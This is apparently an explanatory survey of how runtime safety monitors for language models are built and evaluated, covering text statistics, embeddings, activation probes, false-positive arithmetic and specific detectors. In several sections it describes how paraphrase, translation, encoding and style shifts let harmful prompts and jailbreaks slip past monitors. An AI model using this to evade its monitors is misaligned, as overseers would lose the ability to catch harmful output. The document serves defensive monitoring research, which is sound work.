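# Choosing which representation a runtime safety monitor should watch

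## What a runtime monitor can read, and how its success is measured

A runtime safety monitor is a program that scores each prompt or response while people are using a language model. When the score crosses a limit, the operator can block the response, send the case to a slower check or log it for a human. Developers run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves gaps. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe monitors they built for Google's models and judge current refusal training insufficient as a safeguard.

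The policy model is the model that serves users. A guard model is a separate model whose only task is to judge whether text is safe. A monitor can take its input from either model or from the plain text, and this choice limits what the monitor can detect and who can build it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" The question starts as a string of 43 characters, which software splits into about a dozen tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A program can then compute text statistics such as the length, the word counts, the share of unusual characters, or the perplexity, which measures how badly a general-purpose language model predicts the text. A monitor that reads these statistics may work with only a handful of numbers.

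The operator may also pass the text to a guard model or another text encoder, which turns it into an embedding, a single vector that typically has about 1,000 numbers. The vector has the same length whether the text is a line or a page.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the policy model does next. Each layer computes a vector for every token, taking the surrounding context into account. The model converts the last layer's vectors into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *GAVEL* gives its usual length as 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about 4,000 is common. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token, so every token produces about 131,000 numbers and the carpet question about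 1.6 million.

Monitors use only some of a model's activations, and research groups choose different ones. Kramár and colleagues take one layer from the middle of the model and keep a vector for each token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's monitors, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations of all layers into one long vector per token. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reads a single layer at the last token of the prompt. The inputs to two activation monitors can therefore differ in dimension by a factor of dozens.

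At every position, Llama 3.1 also assigns a probability to each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens. The model picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the response is complete. The response is text, sometimes with written reasoning before the answer. A text monitor can read the prompt, the response or both. One that reads both together is called an exchange classifier.

These signals become available at different times. Text statistics and a guard embedding of the prompt can be computed before the policy model runs. The prompt's activations are available before the first word of the answer. A monitor that waits for the response can take into account what the model did with the request, but the user may already be reading the response when the monitor acts.

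### Who can obtain what

The company that runs the policy model can record all of this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on their own hardware. A customer who sends requests to a closed model over the internet, through an API, gets much less. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, a customer can request the text, log-probabilities for up to 20 likely tokens at each position, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning and an optional moderation check, but not activations. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, according to Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that requests for log-probabilities are ignored when customers access Claude through OpenAI's software library. That route does not return Claude's reasoning either,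 although Anthropic's native API can supply a summary.

Outside evaluators are often in the customer's position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access: black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals), and white-box (all activations and gradients). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to internals is "currently highly limited", and the developer decides what third parties get.

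A business that builds on a closed model can therefore choose among text statistics, embeddings and text monitors. It can also approximate an activation monitor by running the same text through an open-weight model and reading that model's internals. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) did something similar in one experiment in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, replaying responses from smaller models through a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and scoring the activations there. The replay requires an extra pass through a large model. It also captures how the second model processes the text, so the vectors are more like a guard model's embeddings than the policy model's own activations. Duan points out another advantage of text monitors, which is that they are easy to reuse across models, while an activation monitor is tied to one checkpoint, a particular saved version of the model's weights.

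### Three different jobs

People call several kinds of program a monitor, and a good result at one job is weak evidence about another.

A classifier is trained on examples labeled harmful or safe, and it scores each new case by how much it resembles the harmful ones. The classifier is usually a guard model or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal data, with no examples of attacks, and it scores each new input by how far it lies from that data. A drift test compares whole batches, such as yesterday's 10,000 prompts and a reference batch, and returns a single result for whether the two differ.

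During exam season, a tutoring service might receive three times its usual number of chemistry questions. A drift test should report the change, but an anomaly detector should not, because each question is ordinary on its own. A harm classifier should not flag them either, because none are harmful. If a single dangerous request arrives among 10,000 normal ones, it barely changes the statistics of the batch, so a drift test will almost certainly miss it. Only a monitor that scores each request separately could catch it.

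An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of harm. Kramár and colleagues assembled a set of harmless coding requests padded with public source code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. An anomaly detector fitted on short chats would give all of these requests extremely high scores, and every alarm would be false. Harmful requests can also look ordinary. For example, a user might request a short, polite email from the payroll department that asks staff to confirm their bank details by Friday. If the sender is not the payroll department, the email is phishing, but its wording may be no different from that of messages office workers write every day.

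Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote a phishing detection rule that fires when the model is creating content and that content directs someone to click, grant access or give up personal information. Each element is common, and the harm comes from their combination and purpose.

Anomaly detection is still attractive because it needs no examples of the attack. It can catch a kind of misuse that nobody has labelled yet, provided the misuse looks unusual in the representation the detector reads. Whether it does depends on the representation and the traffic, so this has to be measured for each combination of the two.

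### From scores to alarms

Most papers summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it does not depend on how common harm is.

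An operator needs to set a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Calibration means choosing the threshold on data set aside for that purpose, for example at the score that only 1% of safe calibration cases exceed.

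That 1% is a target, and the actual rate on new data can differ substantially. Guan and colleagues tested four probes and two text monitors on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with every threshold set for 1% false positives. On the test data, the actual rates ranged from 0.2% for a text monitor they had fine-tuned to 6.8% for a probe that averages over a moving window of tokens. At these thresholds, the probe flagged 34 times as many safe responses as the text monitor, although both caught 92.8% of harmful responses and the probe's AUROC was only slightly lower (0.971 versus 0.995).

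The error can also be in the helpful direction, with fewer refusals in production than the calibration target. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

A monitor that scores a response while the model is still writing it needs a stricter definition of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a response that is safe as a whole. Longer responses have more steps where this can happen, so a false-alarm rate that is tiny per token can be substantial per response.

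Where to put the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. They weight ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks make up a very small part of real traffic.

### What rare harm does to a good monitor

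If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

The general formula gives the precision, the share of alarms that are true, from the share of harmful cases in the traffic, π, and the two rates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

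When π is very small, the result depends mainly on the false positive rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds five true alarms, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% removes about 9,500 false ones. The table keeps detection at 95%, which is generous because a stricter threshold normally lowers detection.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
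|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

When malicious cases are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it detects 95% of those cases and has a 1% false positive rate. People tend to overlook this, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to language models that act as monitors. Its test assumes that malicious cases are much more common, at 8%, and requires a monitor to detect at least 75% of them with at least 70% precision. None of the models it evaluated met both conditions.

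Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. One detector, a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent called and how the session went, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, its precision would fall to 0.4%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share, so readers can learn very little about deployment from precision figures in such tests.

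A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at the false positive rate its operator needs. For example, a monitor that detects nothing at false positive rates below 0.1%, and every attack from 0.1% up, has an AUROC of 0.999. An operator who can tolerate only 0.05% false positives would catch no attacks with it.

The kind of safe traffic matters as much as the amount. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions but 39% of benign sessions built to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were the plain kind and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to content moderation, where a 0.1% false positive rate makes about half of all detections false if 0.1% of items break the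 rules. Expert review found that most of those errors were borderline content, which is less serious to flag than a clearly harmless question.

Monitors can have very low false-alarm rates. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries. Because the traffic was unlabeled, the trial could not show what share of harmful requests the system caught.

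Confirming a rate that low in a laboratory takes a lot of benign data. The best detector in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 benign sessions, but with so few sessions, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is still 0.4%. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

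## The case for watching word and character statistics

A monitor can count the words and characters in a prompt and compare the results with those for earlier prompts, without needing a neural network trained on safety data. Counting takes very little compute, so an operator can check every exchange. *Baszta* (2026) describes a word-count classifier for Polish text that trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

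Analysts can also see how such a monitor reached its result. In a word-count classifier, every word has a weight, and the words with the largest weights explain the alarm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) uses handwritten scoring rules to detect prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. Each rule that fires adds a fixed number of points, and the monitor logs which rules fired.

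Text statistics stay the same when the operator replaces the policy model. Activations change, so the operator has to check whether a probe trained on the old model still works on the new one. Retraining a monitor that uses text statistics is also predictable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each of their prompt-injection detectors five times with different random seeds. The word-count classifier ended with the same threshold, 0.518, every time, while the thresholds for DeBERTa, a neural text classifier, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

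Some text statistics also have the advantage of low dimension. A prompt's length, share of digits and perplexity are only three numbers, and a few thousand normal prompts are enough to estimate how they vary together. Word counts don't have this advantage. Akinrele and Gowda allow their classifier up to 20,000 entries, one for each word or word pair, about five times the length of a typical activation.

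### How three statistics score one question

The question "How do I kill weeds?" has 20 characters: 15 letters, four spaces and a question mark. A character-class check compares the share of each type with limits set on normal traffic. It might flag any prompt in which fewer than half the characters are letters, so this question would pass. A length check works the same way, but length is a weak indicator of harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that length had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words.

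The average number of characters per token is a better sign of encoded text. Tokenizers store common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, which lowers the average. If a tokenizer splits the gardening question into six tokens, the average is 3.3. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) computed this average for about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 encoded versions of them. Thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer, separated the two groups with at least 99.7% accuracy.

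An n-gram Naive Bayes classifier looks at the words themselves. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words, so single words are 1-grams and pairs are 2-grams. During training, the program counts how often each n-gram occurs in harmful and in safe prompts. It then scores a new prompt by adding up the evidence from each n-gram w, which occurs n(w) times:

log-odds = log [P(harmful) / P(safe)] + Σ n(w) × log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | safe)]

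To prevent a word that is missing from one class from producing a zero, the program usually adds 1 to every count. With V different n-grams in the vocabulary, the estimate becomes:

P(w | class) = (count of w in the class + 1) / (count of all n-grams in the class + V)

The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent evidence. The table applies it to the gardening question, using invented word rates and assuming that half the training prompts were harmful, which makes the first term zero.

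| Word | Rate per 10,000 words, harmful | Rate per 10,000 words, safe | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 200 | 100 | 2 | +0.69 |
| do | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 90 | 120 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| kill | 20 | 1 | 20 | +3.00 |
| weeds | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Whole question | | | 7.5 | +2.01 |

Odds of 7.5 to 1 correspond to an 88% probability of harm, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% would flag a harmless question because of the word "kill". Adding word pairs might correct the error. If "kill weeds" were ten times as common in safe prompts and the other pairs were neutral, the odds would fall to 0.75 to 1. The share of harmful prompts in the traffic matters even more. If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, the first term is −9.2 and the single-word classifier's estimated probability of harm is below 0.1%.

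A perplexity filter ignores the topic and looks only at the probability that a general-purpose language model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)]

Suppose the model gives the six tokens of the gardening question probabilities of 0.002, 0.05, 0.2, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5. Their product is one in ten billion, and the perplexity is about 46, equivalent to choosing among 46 equally likely tokens at each step. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give about 1,000 as the best threshold in one early study, so this question would pass easily.

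### Word counts nearly match probes on familiar data

The best-known evidence for word counts comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper about activation probes. The researchers tested seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, to separate malicious prompts from benign ones using the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt.

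The malicious prompts came from seven public datasets: AdvBench, ForbiddenQuestions, BeaverTailsEval, JailbreakBench, StrongReject, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench. The benign prompts came from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and two datasets of factual questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. Each dataset contributed at most 500 prompts. For the familiar-data test, the researchers paired one malicious dataset with one benign dataset and held back 20% of the prompts.

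The probes were more than 98% accurate on those held-back prompts. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted single words, word pairs or word triples were between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% on most dataset combinations. A method that needs no language model therefore came within a few percentage points of the probes in most cases.

The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one malicious dataset and tested them on datasets not used in training. The table gives the accuracy of the probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. Dolly contains only benign prompts, so accuracy there is the share of prompts the probes classified as benign. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy there is the share they classified as malicious.

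| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

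Probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions did worse still, catching between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench. Larger models did not help, nor did other layers or classifier types in further tests.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by asking GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same sentences to remove the original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as safe. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned to detect instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harm.

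### What the result means for probes and for word counts

A badly placed threshold could explain some of the missed attacks, but not all of them. The Gemma-3-27b probe flagged 20.8% of the benign Dolly prompts and only 16.5% of the malicious HarmBench prompts, so at that threshold it did worse than random flagging. A likely reason is the form of the prompts. In the training data, the benign prompts (Alpaca) are mostly instructions and the malicious ones (BeaverTailsEval) are mostly questions, but the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do well on the training data and fail on both malicious test sets.

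*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports similar evidence. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes usually ranked safe prompts above malicious ones.

These experiments show that a probe trained on two datasets with different styles can learn the styles, not that activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Better training data also changes the result. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), probes trained on many datasets caught about 70% of the harmful prompts from a dataset they hadn't seen, and Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest, beat word counts on that dataset.

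Tsatsos then tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with some ordinary instructions added. The probes' AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.840, so they still usually ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones. But thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The paper by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence for word counts than it first appears. It gives Naive Bayes results only for familiar data, where the two classes use visibly different vocabulary. A classifier can reach 95% on such a test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

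Classifiers that count words or characters have also lost accuracy on new data. The best text-only classifier in Tsatsos's experiments, which counted short runs of characters, fell from an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest to 0.640 on OR-Bench. The word-count classifier in *Baszta* scored 0.868 on familiar Polish data, averaged over harm categories, and 0.462 on an unseen dataset. Its neural counterpart fell slightly further, from 0.911 to 0.496. Nearly equal scores on familiar data are therefore a good reason to run a word-count baseline beside every probe, as Tsatsos recommends, but not to rely on the baseline alone.

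### Perplexity filters after 2023

Perplexity filters attracted attention in 2023 because the automated attacks of the time added strings of gibberish to harmful requests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored its least predictable stretch of ten tokens. Both caught at least 99% of the garbled prompts on all five models. The researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so every such request passed.

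The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. At 6%, a million exchanges would produce about 60,000 false alarms. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for blocking prompts, but thought the filter could be useful for sending suspicious ones to other defences.

Later work has further narrowed the role of perplexity filters. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one at Google DeepMind on emails that contained hidden instructions. Against unreadable machine-generated text, it detected 75% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms on the benign emails, and 68% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1% false alarms. It did poorly against attacks in readable language. The filter can add almost no computation because the model computes token probabilities anyway.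 Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may set off false alarms.

Pratap and colleagues ran a variant of the filter based on token ratios on 100 fluent prompts designed to get harmful answers. It detected none of them across six models and five thresholds, a total of 3,000 records. Those records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be, but the outcome fits the filter's original purpose of finding statistically strange text. Even for encoded text, characters per token is now an option that takes less computation. Zychlinski and Kainan found that it clearly separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones, while perplexity alone did not.

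### Different words with the same meaning

The main objection to all these statistics is that they describe wording, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. A paraphrase replaces words that a Naive Bayes classifier has counted, and a translation replaces nearly all of them. If a user asks the gardening question in German, a classifier trained on English has no counts for most of the words, so its score stays close to the starting value. Character statistics have a similar problem. In Zychlinski and Kainan's tests, characters per token became much worse at separating encoded text from ordinary text once the ordinary text included Chinese and Arabic, so they added a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts first.

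Perplexity can rise more when a change preserves a sentence's meaning than when it reverses it. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the language model GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" preserves the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045, enough to cross a threshold of 1,000.

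New topics can cause false alarms even when nobody is trying to avoid detection. Shire and Kim's word-count classifier still detected attacks in legal text, but it also flagged 25% of the benign legal prompts. When a monitor is applied to responses, their style can cause false alarms too. The word-count detector in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) had learned to associate harmful answers with an instructional tone, so it gave high scores to safe answers and refusals that contained structured explanations.

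Supporters can reply that sensitivity to wording is useful in a drift test, where the operator wants to notice new topics, and that neural text classifiers share many of these errors. Shire and Kim tested classifiers on benign prompts about security from public sources. Their word-count classifier had a false positive rate of 24% at best, while DeBERTa averaged 23% and DistilBERT, a smaller neural classifier, averaged 28%. Akinrele and Gowda found that neural classifiers performed best overall, but word counts remained competitive on a test whose benign prompts contained words typical of attacks.

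## The case for watching a guard model's embeddings

A prompt's embedding can stay nearly the same when every word changes, because developers train text encoders to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For example, a good multilingual encoder places "How do I kill weeds?" close to its German translation, although the two share no words.

Closeness usually means cosine similarity. A program scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

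The encoder needs only text, so an operator can place one copy in front of many policy models, including closed models reached through an API. Replacing the policy model leaves the embeddings of user prompts unchanged. Encoders can also be fast. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with 137 million parameters that scores a prompt in 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that running three encoders alongside a policy model and checking its output about every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. The policy model had only 125 million parameters, so the relative slowdown would probably be smaller with a model of ordinary size.

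### Comparing prompts with a list of known attacks

The simplest design stores the embeddings of known harmful prompts and flags any prompt whose embedding is close to one of them. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) started with 15,237 unsafe English prompts. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also judged it unsafe, which left 13,811. They then used BGE-M3, a general-purpose multilingual encoder, to turn each prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

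A new prompt x gets the highest cosine similarity between its own embedding f(x) and any stored embedding c:

score(x) = max over all stored c of f(x) · c

If a prompt has similarities of 0.41, 0.58 and 0.81 with three stored prompts, its score is the highest of these, 0.81, and a threshold of 0.79 would flag it. The method requires no training, and the stored prompts can stay in English.

Alanova and colleagues translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation programs. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the codebook caught at a false positive rate of about 1%.

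| Test set | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety (also the source of the codebook) | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

Translation made much less difference than the choice of test set. The encoder carried meaning across languages, but the list of stored prompts was a weak point. Attacks in the second dataset follow a few standard templates that the stored prompts resemble. Aegis covers many kinds of harm in many forms, and AUROC on it was only about 0.6 in every language.

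A longer list can produce more false positives, because adding entries can raise a safe prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. In a test with a looser threshold, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised detection of English attacks from 95% to 98%, but it also raised false positives from 63% to 80%.

The researchers also used the codebook to filter prompts to three policy models, including the closed GPT-3.5. On the first dataset, it reduced successful attacks by 96% on average. That result can't come from a threshold set for 1% false positives. In one of the Russian tests, the published figures imply that eight of 500 harmful prompts got past the filter, whereas the 1% threshold would have let through nearly 400. An operator would have to accept many more false alarms to get the 96% reduction.

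### What safety training keeps and discards

A general-purpose encoder such as BGE-M3 groups texts by subject, so it may place a toxicology student's question about arsenic close to a poisoner's. Safety training changes the encoder so that it places them further apart.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured the effect by testing the same sentence encoder before and after such training. They showed it pairs of texts and adjusted it so that pairs with the same label (both harmful or both harmless) became more similar than mixed pairs. They then sorted the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and used the average of each cluster as a prototype. A new text gets its score from its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b, where distance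 is 1 minus cosine similarity:

harm score = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

The constant T controls how sharply the score responds. With T = 0.1, a text at distance 0.3 from a harmful prototype and 0.5 from a harmless one scores 0.88.

Safety training raised the prototype detector's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four datasets. A linear classifier gained 3.8 to 12.6 points from the same training and did about as well as the prototype detector on most of the data, so the encoder matters more than the rule applied to its output. The prototype detector's AUROC was 0.986 on WildGuardMix and 0.990 on WildJailbreak, two collections of ordinary and adversarial prompts.

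Much of that accuracy is specific to the training data. When Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC over 12 pairings was 0.77. In two pairings, some prompts appeared in both the training and the test data, and without them the average is 0.73. The detector beat Llama Guard 3 by 0.17 to 0.31 in AUROC on the original tests, but the encoder had trained on each dataset and Llama Guard had not.

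Training for a classification task can also discard information that an anomaly detector needs. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) compared encoders before and after ordinary classification training. Before training, texts from one domain formed a single cluster, and texts from other domains lay outside it. Training split that cluster into one per class, and unfamiliar texts could end up in one of the new clusters. With one unfamiliar dataset, the untrained encoder caught 95% of the new texts with no false alarms, while the best trained version had a false positive rate of 24.8%. Untrained encoders did worst when the new texts came from the same domain as the old ones. An operator may therefore prefer a general encoder for detecting new subjects and a safety-trained encoder for detecting harm within familiar subjects.

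Qiu and Li tried to preserve more detail by training their encoder further to separate groups of harmful prompts. The groups became much more distinct, but harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together. The prototype detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails, though it barely changed on a third, smaller dataset.

Some of what a guard model computes never reaches its output. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) points out that standard guard models classify text from their last layer alone. Its detector, SIREN, combines safety-related values from all layers of a language model and outperformed existing guard models. An operator who runs a guard model can also read all of its layers.

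### AdaptiveGuard: flagging unfamiliar prompts and learning from them

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard after working on a customer-service assistant for Transurban, a toll-road operator. They were concerned that after a guard had finished training, people would find new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety measures. In their first test, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. Three known jailbreak techniques reduced this to 50%, 20% and 12%.

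Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard by training GPT-2, a small, old language model, to classify 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. A second training objective pushed the model's confidence scores for these prompts away from its scores for 17,176 known jailbreaks. Unlike a strict anomaly detector, AdaptiveGuard was therefore trained on examples of attacks.

For each new prompt x, the system averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer to get a feature vector f(x). It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of each class, μ_c:

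d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Take two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A prompt that differs from the mean by 2 units in both has a distance of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. Nearly all of this comes from the second feature, because ordinary prompts vary much less in it than in the first.

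The anomaly score is the smaller of the two class distances. A plainly worded harmful prompt lies near the unsafe mean and gets a low score, so the ordinary classifier has to catch it. A prompt far from both means gets a high score. The best threshold was the score that 99% of training prompts fell below.

The researchers tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. The system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was set to flag 1%.

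Each flagged prompt then triggers a small retraining step. AdaptiveGuard uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It reached its best detection of a new attack type after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

These results may be too favourable. All the ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters, while jailbreaks are often much longer or contain encoded text, so part of the distance could reflect length and format. A simple length check would have been a useful comparison.

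The retraining test used only jailbreaks that the system had flagged correctly, so every update used correct labels. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, a 3.5% false positive rate would produce about 35,000 false flags and fewer than 100 true ones. If the guard were retrained to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, most of its training examples would be mislabeled, so someone would have to check the flags before each update.

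Retraining on harmless data can also damage a guard. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) retrained three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful test prompts before retraining and none afterwards. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models store the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions, which retraining can easily overwrite. The test had only 20 harmful prompts and looked for refusal phrases, a poor measure for a model meant to output a label. All of Granite Guardian's answers became incoherent, so retraining may have broken the model more generally. Either way, an operator needs to repeat the safety tests after any update to the guard.

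### Trust The Typical: a model of safe text only

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector without training on any attacks. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and computed their embeddings with three general-purpose encoders. The detector uses each prompt's neighbours in embedding space.

Each safe reference prompt is the centre of a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest reference neighbour. Each new prompt also has a ball, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the batch. Four features describe how the two groups overlap. Two are called precision and recall, but they differ from the measures of alarm quality with those names.

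| Feature | What it measures | Depends on the rest of the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies in any reference ball | No |
| Density | How many reference balls contain it | No |
| Recall | What share of reference prompts lie in its own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | Whether any reference prompt lies in its own ball | Yes |

With three encoders, this gives 12 numbers per prompt instead of about 3,000. The researchers then fit one of two models to the numbers for safe prompts. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the data. Either model gives a high anomaly score to prompts unlike the safe ones.

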